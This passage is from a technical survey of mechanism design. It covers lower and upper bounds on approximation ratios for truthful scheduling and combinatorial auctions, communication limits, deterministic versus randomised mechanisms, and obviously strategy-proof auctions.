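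But then A would lose task 1 just as it became slightly faster at it, and keep task 2 although it had become much slower at it, which truthfulness does not allow. A lottery could satisfy the incentive condition by sometimes giving task 2 to B in the second case, but those 200 hours would add more to the average time than the better schedule saves. Every truthful mechanism averages at least 2 hours, and the ratio tends to 4/3 as the small numbers shrink.

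Randomisation helps in this setting too. Mu'alem found a distribution, again with two machines and two tasks, for which the expected makespan of the best deterministic mechanism is at least 8/7 times that of the best randomised mechanism.

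## Combinatorial auctions: bounds that come from limited communication

VCG does badly at scheduling because the designer there cares about the makespan. In a combinatorial auction the designer wants to maximise total value, so VCG is truthful and optimal, but it may need a huge amount of information. There are $n$ bidders and $m$ different items, and a bundle can be worth more or less to a bidder than the sum of its parts. A complete report therefore contains a number for each of the $2^m - 1$ non-empty bundles. With 50 items, that is more than $10^{15}$ numbers per bidder.

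For most types of valuation, any procedure that always finds the best allocation needs exponentially many bits of communication in $m$, even if all bidders are honest. The bounds in this section therefore apply to mechanisms with limited communication, usually a polynomial number of bits in $n$ and $m$, and most of them are unconditional.

### Types of valuation and the best known ratios

How much a mechanism can achieve depends on what the bidders may want:

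- **General:** a bidder may have any values, as long as extra items never make a bundle worth less.
- **Subadditive:** two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.
- **XOS:** the bidder has several lists of item values, and a bundle is worth its total on whichever list gives the highest total.
- **Submodular:** the more items a bidder already has, the less a further item adds.
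- **Gross substitutes:** if some items become more expensive, the bidder still wants the items whose prices stayed the same.

Each type is a special case of the one above it. The table shows the best ratios for polynomial communication reported in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) and later papers. Ratios that grow with $m$ omit constant factors.

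| Valuations | Honest bidders | Deterministic truthful | Universally truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | $\sqrt m$ | $m/\log m$ | $\sqrt m$ |
| Subadditive | 2 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $(\log\log m)^3$ |
| XOS | 1.58 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $(\log\log m)^2$ |
| Submodular | at most 1.58 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $(\log\log m)^2$ |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gross-substitutes valuations are the easy case, because polynomial communication is enough to find the best allocation and compute the VCG payments.

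For the other types, the best known deterministic mechanisms run VCG on a restricted set of allocations. Bidders still cannot gain by lying, for the same reason as in ordinary VCG. Qiu and Weinberg describe an earlier mechanism of this kind by Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira. Its simplest form considers only allocations that give all items to one bidder or at most one item to each bidder. With 100 items, each bidder reports 101 numbers, one for each item and one for the full set.

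For subadditive bidders, this mechanism has a ratio of at most $2\sqrt m$. In the best allocation, at most $\sqrt m$ bidders get $\sqrt m$ items or more. If these bidders account for at least half of the total value, one of them has at least $1/(2\sqrt m)$ of the optimum, and the mechanism can give that bidder everything. Otherwise, the bidders with smaller bundles account for more than half, and the mechanism can give each of them one item worth at least $1/\sqrt m$ of their bundle.

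Qiu and Weinberg lowered the approximation ratio to the order of $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ by letting bidders choose among many ways of grouping the $m$ items into chunks. They also proved that no VCG-type mechanism can do much better. Another kind of deterministic truthful mechanism might, but nobody has found one.

### A lottery that learns prices

If the auctioneer knew good prices for the items, bidders could come one at a time and each buy their favourite bundle among the items left. For XOS valuations, there are always prices at which this sale achieves at least a constant fraction of the optimum. A truthful mechanism has to find such prices without letting bidders influence the prices they face.

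Mechanisms of this kind improved steadily. Dobzinski (2016), in *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders*, traces the ratio for submodular bidders from $\log^2 m$ to $\log m$ and lowers it to $\sqrt{\log m}$. The mechanism by Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla (2020), in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, which achieves the ratios in the table, finds prices by binary search:

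1. A fair coin for each bidder decides whether they join a sample. The bidders in the sample take part in a second-price auction for all items together. With probability 1/2 this auction is final. Otherwise nobody in the sample gets anything, and the highest bid $\psi$ serves only to show how large the values are.
2. The candidate prices for each item are 0 and the powers of two times $\psi$ from about $\psi/m^3$ to $\psi/2$. With 1,000 items there are 31 of them, and the mechanism adds one more to make 32.
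3. The remaining bidders split at random into six groups, one for each of five search rounds and one for a last sale.
4. In each search round, one group takes part in a sale at the middle candidate price for every item. If an item sells, the mechanism discards the lower half of its candidates, and otherwise the upper half. After five rounds, one price is left for the last sale.
5. The mechanism has drawn one of the six sales at random, and only that one counts. The others are practice runs.

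Each bidder attends only one sale, whose prices depend only on earlier groups. This is true for every result of the coin tosses, so the mechanism is universally truthful.

The search can go wrong, but each mistake creates value somewhere else. Suppose the right price for a painting is 8, and Anna should get it. There are three possibilities:

- The search ends at 8. The painting is then in the last sale at the right price.
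- The painting sells for more than 8 in one of the search rounds. If that round counts, the buyer values the painting enough to make up for Anna not getting it.
- Nobody buys the painting in some round although it costs 8 or less. If Anna had been in that group, she could have bought it.

In each case, a bidder has to be in the right group and the right sale has to count. With six groups, both happen with probability 1/36. In general, the number of groups is on the order of $\log\log m$, which is why the ratio is $(\log\log m)^2$. For subadditive bidders, the ratio is worse by another factor of $\log\log m$, because the prices available to the proof are worse.

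As $m$ goes from a thousand to a million, $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ rises from 10 to 224 and $(\log\log m)^2$ from 11 to 19, ignoring constants. Nobody knows whether a constant ratio is possible.

### When the auctioneer may ask only for values

The sales rely on *demand queries*, which ask a bidder for their favourite bundle at given prices. A *value query* asks what one bundle is worth. If we ignore incentives, value queries are enough for a constant ratio with submodular bidders. But a truthful mechanism that makes only polynomially many value queries has a ratio of at least some fixed power of $m$.

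This limit also applies to randomised mechanisms. In 2011, Dobzinski proved a bound for universally truthful mechanisms, and Dughmi and Vondrák proved one for truthfulness in expectation. Under a computational hardness assumption, Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024) also report a related bound close to $\sqrt m$ for randomised truthful mechanisms that run in polynomial time, in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*. The best deterministic mechanisms nearly match this bound, so randomisation gains almost nothing in this setting.

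The price-learning lottery beats these bounds because its bidders find their own favourite bundles at given prices. Finding such a bundle can be NP-hard, but reporting it takes only $m$ bits. A limit on communication therefore permits these demand queries, whereas a limit on computing time or on value queries can rule them out.

### Truthfulness when bidders can react to each other

In earlier sections, all agents reported at the same time. In an auction with several rounds, bidders can react to what others have said, so there are two versions of truthfulness. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) explains the difference with a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids one after the other.

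Suppose Anna values a painting at 10 and bids before Ben in a second-price auction. Ben plans to bid 9 if Anna bids 10, and 0 otherwise. If Anna bids 10, she pays 9 and gains 1. If she bids 11, she pays nothing and gains 10. Anna therefore does better by lying here, but she would have no reason to lie if Ben always bid his own value.

An auction is *ex-post truthful* if honesty is best for a bidder as long as each of the other bidders follows the protocol for some valuation. It is *dominant-strategy truthful* if honesty is best whatever the others do, including plans like Ben's. In the table above, "truthful" means ex-post truthful. By the revelation principle, an auctioneer can turn any ex-post truthful auction into a dominant-strategy truthful one by asking all bidders for complete reports at once, but these reports may take exponentially many bits.

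Dobzinski had earlier proved that when there are two bidders and the domain includes all XOS valuations, every ex-post truthful mechanism has a version that meets the stronger dominant-strategy requirement with only polynomially more communication. Dobzinski and colleagues showed that this fails for three bidders with general valuations.

For two bidders with gross-substitutes valuations, every dominant-strategy mechanism that always finds the best allocation needs exponentially many bits, although an ex-post truthful implementation of VCG needs only polynomially many. Approximation can remove this extra communication in simpler auctions. If the $m$ items are identical and each further copy is worth less to a bidder, a dominant-strategy mechanism needs at least on the order of $m \log m$ bits to find the exact optimum. But a mechanism can come within any fixed percentage of the optimum using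 a number of queries polynomial in $\log m$.

### The bounds for deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms

With different items, approximation helps much less. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, proves lower bounds for deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms that exchange at most $2^\gamma$ bits, for any $\gamma$ between $\log m$ and $m$. Up to constant factors, the ratio is at least

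$$\frac m\gamma \;\text{(general)}, \qquad \left(\frac m\gamma\right)^{1/5} \;\text{(XOS)}, \qquad \left(\frac m\gamma\right)^{1/7} \;\text{(gross substitutes)}.$$

Polynomial communication means that $\gamma$ is on the order of $\log m$. The bounds assume that no bidder pays more than their bundle is worth and that the auction never pays anyone. The bound for general valuations is tight, because a mechanism by Qiu and Weinberg matches it. The other two bounds describe growth for very large $m$. With the constants in the proof, the gross-substitutes bound exceeds 1 only if $m/\gamma$ is above about $2 \times 10^{20}$.

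The proof generalises Ben's plan in the serial auction to a *contingent strategy*, in which a bidder waits to see what another bidder says and then behaves helpfully or destructively in response. A dominant-strategy mechanism must make every such plan harmless. It can guarantee the first bidder a good result whatever the others do later, or it can make the others commit before they see the first bidder's message.

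Suppose the mechanism has a ratio of 5, and one item is a painting, with all other items worth very little by comparison. In the first round in which anybody's message depends on their valuation, suppose Anna sends one message if the painting is worth 100 to her and a different one if it is worth 200. Ben's value for it is either 1 or a million, and nobody else wants it.

- If Anna's value is 100 or 200 and Ben's is 1, Anna must get the painting, and she pays at most her value.
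- If Anna's value is 1,000 and Ben's is a million, Ben must get it, so Anna gains nothing.

When Anna's value is 1,000, her message must differ from at least one of her messages for 100 and 200. Suppose it differs from the message for 100. If Ben sends the same first message for both of his values, he can see Anna's message before choosing which value to act on. He can then act as if his value were 1 if she sent the message for 100, and as if it were a million otherwise. If Anna's value is 1,000, she gets nothing by being honest, but by acting as if her value were 100 she gets the painting for at most 100 and gains at least 900. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy.

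So Ben's first message must distinguish the two values, and the same goes for every bidder other than Anna. To ensure that such a first round exists, Qiu lets the bidders' values range over a huge number of scales. As long as nobody's message depends on their valuation, the messages reveal no information about the valuations, and with limited communication the protocol ends before it has gone through all the scales.

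### From many rounds to one

The next step uses contingent strategies against Ben. As his value for the painting rises in tiny steps, his first message changes at some point. The versions of Ben just below and just above this point have almost identical valuations, but the other bidders can tell them apart by their messages, so they could cooperate with the upper version and obstruct the lower one. If this hurt the lower version, he would gain by pretending to be the upper one. The mechanism must therefore guarantee the lower version almost as much utility as the upper version gets when everybody cooperates, whatever the others do after the first round.

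In Dobzinski and colleagues' earlier proof for general valuations, a bidder gets either the full value of a bundle or nothing, so the proof needs only a guarantee of positive utility. An XOS or gross-substitutes bidder could have positive utility while getting only a small part of the possible value. Qiu solves this by occasionally doubling a bundle's value. Suppose a bundle is worth 10 to Ben and he wins it in normal play, paying at most 10. If it were worth 20 to him, he could act the same way and gain at least 10. Ben wants a very long list of bundles, and a short first message can rule out doubling for at most a few of them. His message is therefore usually consistent with the bundle being worth 20 to him, so the mechanism has to guarantee a bidder with that value a utility of nearly 10.

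A referee who sees only the first-round messages can therefore calculate what the mechanism must be able to guarantee each bidder, and allocate the items accordingly. This gives a *simultaneous protocol*, in which all bidders send one message at the same time and the referee then decides. The protocol need not be strategyproof, and its approximation ratio is almost as good as the original mechanism's. A lower bound for simultaneous protocols is therefore also a lower bound for deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms.

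Qiu's hard input for simultaneous protocols divides the bidders into groups. A group might have 100 bidders and a list of about a million bundles, each wanted by exactly one member. One bundle consists of items that only this group can use, and the rest consist of items from a small pool that every group needs. Most of the possible value therefore comes from giving each group its private bundle. The referee knows which bundle is private, but the members do not.

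With a second round, the referee could name the bundle and ask who wants it, but in a single round each member would have to describe a large part of the list. If a group's messages total fewer than about 100 bits, the referee finds the right member with probability at most 2%, hardly better than a random guess. In general, with groups of $\eta$ bidders and a list of $2^\gamma$ bundles, a simultaneous protocol needs at least $2^\gamma/\eta^2$ bits to achieve a ratio of $\eta/40$. How large $\eta$ can be depends on how much the bundles must overlap for a given type of valuation, and this gives the exponents 1/5 and 1/7.

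### What this proves about randomisation

Qiu's bounds separate deterministic from randomised dominant-strategy mechanisms. With polynomial communication and XOS bidders, the best deterministic ratio is at least on the order of $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$, while the randomised price-learning mechanism achieves $(\log\log m)^2$. Every auction this mechanism can draw is dominant-strategy truthful, because each bidder's prices are fixed before that bidder chooses.

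For general valuations, Dobzinski and colleagues had already found such a gap between deterministic and randomised mechanisms. With polynomial communication, no deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism achieves a ratio of $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, but a randomised one achieves a ratio on the order of $\sqrt m$. Qiu's bound raises the deterministic lower bound to $m/\log m$.

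For gross-substitutes valuations, a deterministic mechanism can be optimal if it only has to be ex-post truthful. If it has to be dominant-strategy truthful, its approximation ratio grows at least like $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$, and randomisation reduces this to $(\log\log m)^2$ or less.

### Ex-post truthfulness: only constant factors

Without the stronger requirement, the known deterministic lower bounds are far smaller. Showing that truthful play is not a best response to some contingent strategy no longer rules out a mechanism, because each bidder may assume that the others follow the protocol.

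Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020), in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*, proved the first bound that separates truthful mechanisms from protocols that assume honest bidders, when both use polynomial communication. For two XOS bidders, no such deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below $240/179 \approx 1.341$, while a protocol for honest bidders achieves $4/3$. The proof starts from Dobzinski's theorem that any deterministic truthful mechanism for two XOS bidders can be turned into a simultaneous protocol with the same ratio, then shows that a simultaneous protocol needs exponentially many bits to beat $240/179$. The approach also covers some lotteries, and Qiu cites the result as a bound on universally truthful mechanisms. The gap is less than 1%, but it proves that randomisation cannot remove all of the loss caused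 by requiring truthfulness.

For three bidders, Ron and colleagues raised the deterministic bound to $1 + \sqrt3 \approx 2.73$, compared with 2 for honest bidders. Their proof uses two subadditive bidders, Anna and Ben, and a third, Carla, who wants one particular bundle and nothing else. Let $c$ be the largest total value that Anna and Ben can get from all the items, and let $p$ be the price at which the auction offers Carla her bundle. There are two bad cases:

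- Carla's value is just above $p$, so she buys. Without her bundle, Anna and Ben get almost nothing. The total is about $p$, but it could have been $c$.
- Carla's value is just below $p$, so she doesn't buy. Anna and Ben would have managed equally well without her bundle, so the optimum is about $c + p$. But with polynomial communication, the auction cannot guarantee more than $c/2$ from two subadditive bidders.

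The ratios are $c/p$ and $2(c+p)/c$. Raising the price $p$ lowers the first and raises the second, and they are equal at $p \approx 0.366\,c$, where both are about 2.73. In the input used for the proof, finding out how much Anna and Ben need Carla's bundle takes exponentially many bits of communication, so the price cannot depend on how much they need it.

This argument does not extend to large auctions. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) shows that with many subadditive bidders and many like Carla, no protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee a ratio better than 3, even if the bidders are honest. A lower bound of 2.73 therefore does not show that truthfulness makes the problem harder. For many submodular or XOS bidders, the best deterministic truthful ratio could still be anywhere from a small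 constant to $\sqrt{m/\log m}$, so it is not known whether randomisation is necessary.

### Two bidders and universal guarantees

Qiu also proved that no lottery over dominant-strategy mechanisms achieves a ratio of 1.0001 with less than exponential communication, even for two bidders with simple gross-substitutes valuations.

The proof uses Yao's principle to reduce the problem to a deterministic mechanism that does well on average. Anna's valuation encodes exponentially many bits, and the best allocation depends on one that only Ben can identify. In an ordinary protocol, Ben would name the bit and Anna would reveal it. But each bidder also has a special item whose price depends on the other's behaviour. If Anna's first message depends on her valuation, Ben could use it to decide whether to make her item expensive, so the mechanism must make him commit in the first round. Anna could then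 exploit Ben's message by adapting her later behaviour to it, unless her own first message already reveals the bit that matters. Since she does not know which bit that is, she has to reveal almost all of them.

Lotteries can nevertheless do better than the simplest deterministic auction, which sells all items together to the higher bidder and has a ratio of 2 for two bidders. For two submodular bidders, Qiu found a lottery over dominant-strategy mechanisms with a ratio of $(1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$. It hands out some items at random and sells the rest in separate auctions, where the bidder who reports the higher value for an item may buy it at the other's reported value.

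Separate auctions and random allocation each do well where the other does poorly. Suppose there are ten items, and Anna and Ben each need only one. Any item is worth 1.01 to Anna and 1 to Ben. In the separate auctions, Anna has the right to buy every item but buys only one, and Ben gets nothing. Random allocation almost always gives each of them at least one item. If the values of the items add up, the separate auctions are optimal, and random allocation may lose half of the value. Nobody knows whether a deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can achieve an approximation ratio below 2 for two submodular bidders.

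### Auctions in which honesty is obviously best

A dominant strategy can be hard to recognise. In a sealed second-price auction, an honest bidder may lose and gain nothing, while a bidder who exaggerates may win cheaply. To see that exaggerating never helps, a bidder has to compare the two strategies against each possible set of rival bids. This comparison is unnecessary if the price rises gradually until only one bidder is left, because leaving early gains nothing and staying after the price exceeds one's value can only lead to a loss. Ron and Schoepflin point out that people are more likely to bid honestly in the rising-price auction.

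The rising-price auction is *obviously strategy-proof*, the stricter condition from an earlier section, which requires the worst outcome of honesty to be at least as good as the best outcome of any departure. Besides the lottery with a ratio of 4 for bidders whose item values add up, lotteries achieve constant ratios in two other cases where deterministic auctions cannot beat the smaller of $m$ and $n$. If each bidder wants only one item, the ratio is $e \approx 2.72$, and no lottery beats 8/7. If the items are identical and each bidder wants either a privately known number of them or nothing, the ratio is 400, and no lottery beats 6/5.

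With probability 1/2, the mechanism with a ratio of 400 sells all items together in a rising-price auction. Otherwise, it puts each bidder in a sample with probability 1/2 and asks the sampled bidders for their values, which they have no reason to lie about because they cannot win. The other bidders then come one at a time and buy as many items as they like for $O/(10m)$ each, where $O$ is the largest total value that the sampled bidders could get.

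If one bidder values all the items together at 1% of the optimum or more, the rising-price auction is enough. Otherwise, with probability at least 1/2, the sample and the remaining bidders could each reach at least a fifth of the optimum, so the price per item is between $1/(50m)$ and $1/(10m)$ of the optimum.

- If the sale sells at least half of the items, the buyers value them at 1% of the optimum or more.
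- If it sells fewer, nobody has left because of a shortage. Such a bidder would have been willing to buy more than half of the items and so would value them at over 1% of the optimum. The bidders who found the price too high account for at most a tenth of the optimum, so the buyers get at least another tenth.

The sale happens with probability 1/2 and the sample is good with probability at least 1/2, so the expected value is at least 1/400 of the optimum.

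The lower bound of 6/5 needs only two tickets and two bidders. The adversary draws one of five inputs:

| Probability | Anna's value | Ben's value | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 for one ticket | 1 for one ticket | one each |
| 1/6 | 100 for the pair | 1 for one ticket | both to Anna |
| 1/6 | 101 for one ticket | 10,000 for the pair | both to Ben |
| 1/6 | 1 for one ticket | 100 for the pair | both to Ben |
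| 1/6 | 10,000 for the pair | 101 for one ticket | both to Anna |

A bidder who wants the pair gets no value from a single ticket. A deterministic auction that misses the best allocation on even one of these inputs loses about a sixth of the optimum on average, and an obviously strategy-proof auction must miss it on at least one. To see why, suppose such an auction always finds the best allocation, and Anna is the first bidder whose message depends on her valuation. Suppose also that she values one ticket at 101. If she is honest, Ben may be willing to pay 10,000 for the pair, and then she gets nothing.

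If she acts as if a ticket were worth 1 and Ben also values one at 1, she gets a ticket for at most 1 and gains at least 100. If she acts as if the pair were worth 10,000 and faces the same Ben, she gets both tickets for at most 100, since the auction would also sell them to an Anna who values the pair at 100. She then gains at least 1. In both cases, she can gain more by lying than she would in the worst case of telling the truth, so her message must be the same for all three valuations. This contradicts the assumption that her message depends on her valuation. By Yao's principle, the bound also holds for lotteries, and it approaches 6/5 as the large numbers grow.

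For richer valuations, Ron and Schoepflin observe that the best known lotteries with polynomial communication are already obviously strategy-proof, so even this strict requirement does not worsen the best known ratios. They leave open whether such a lottery can achieve a constant ratio for submodular bidders. A bound that grows with $m$ would need a different kind of input, because with only five possible inputs, an auction that fails on one still gets most of the value on average.
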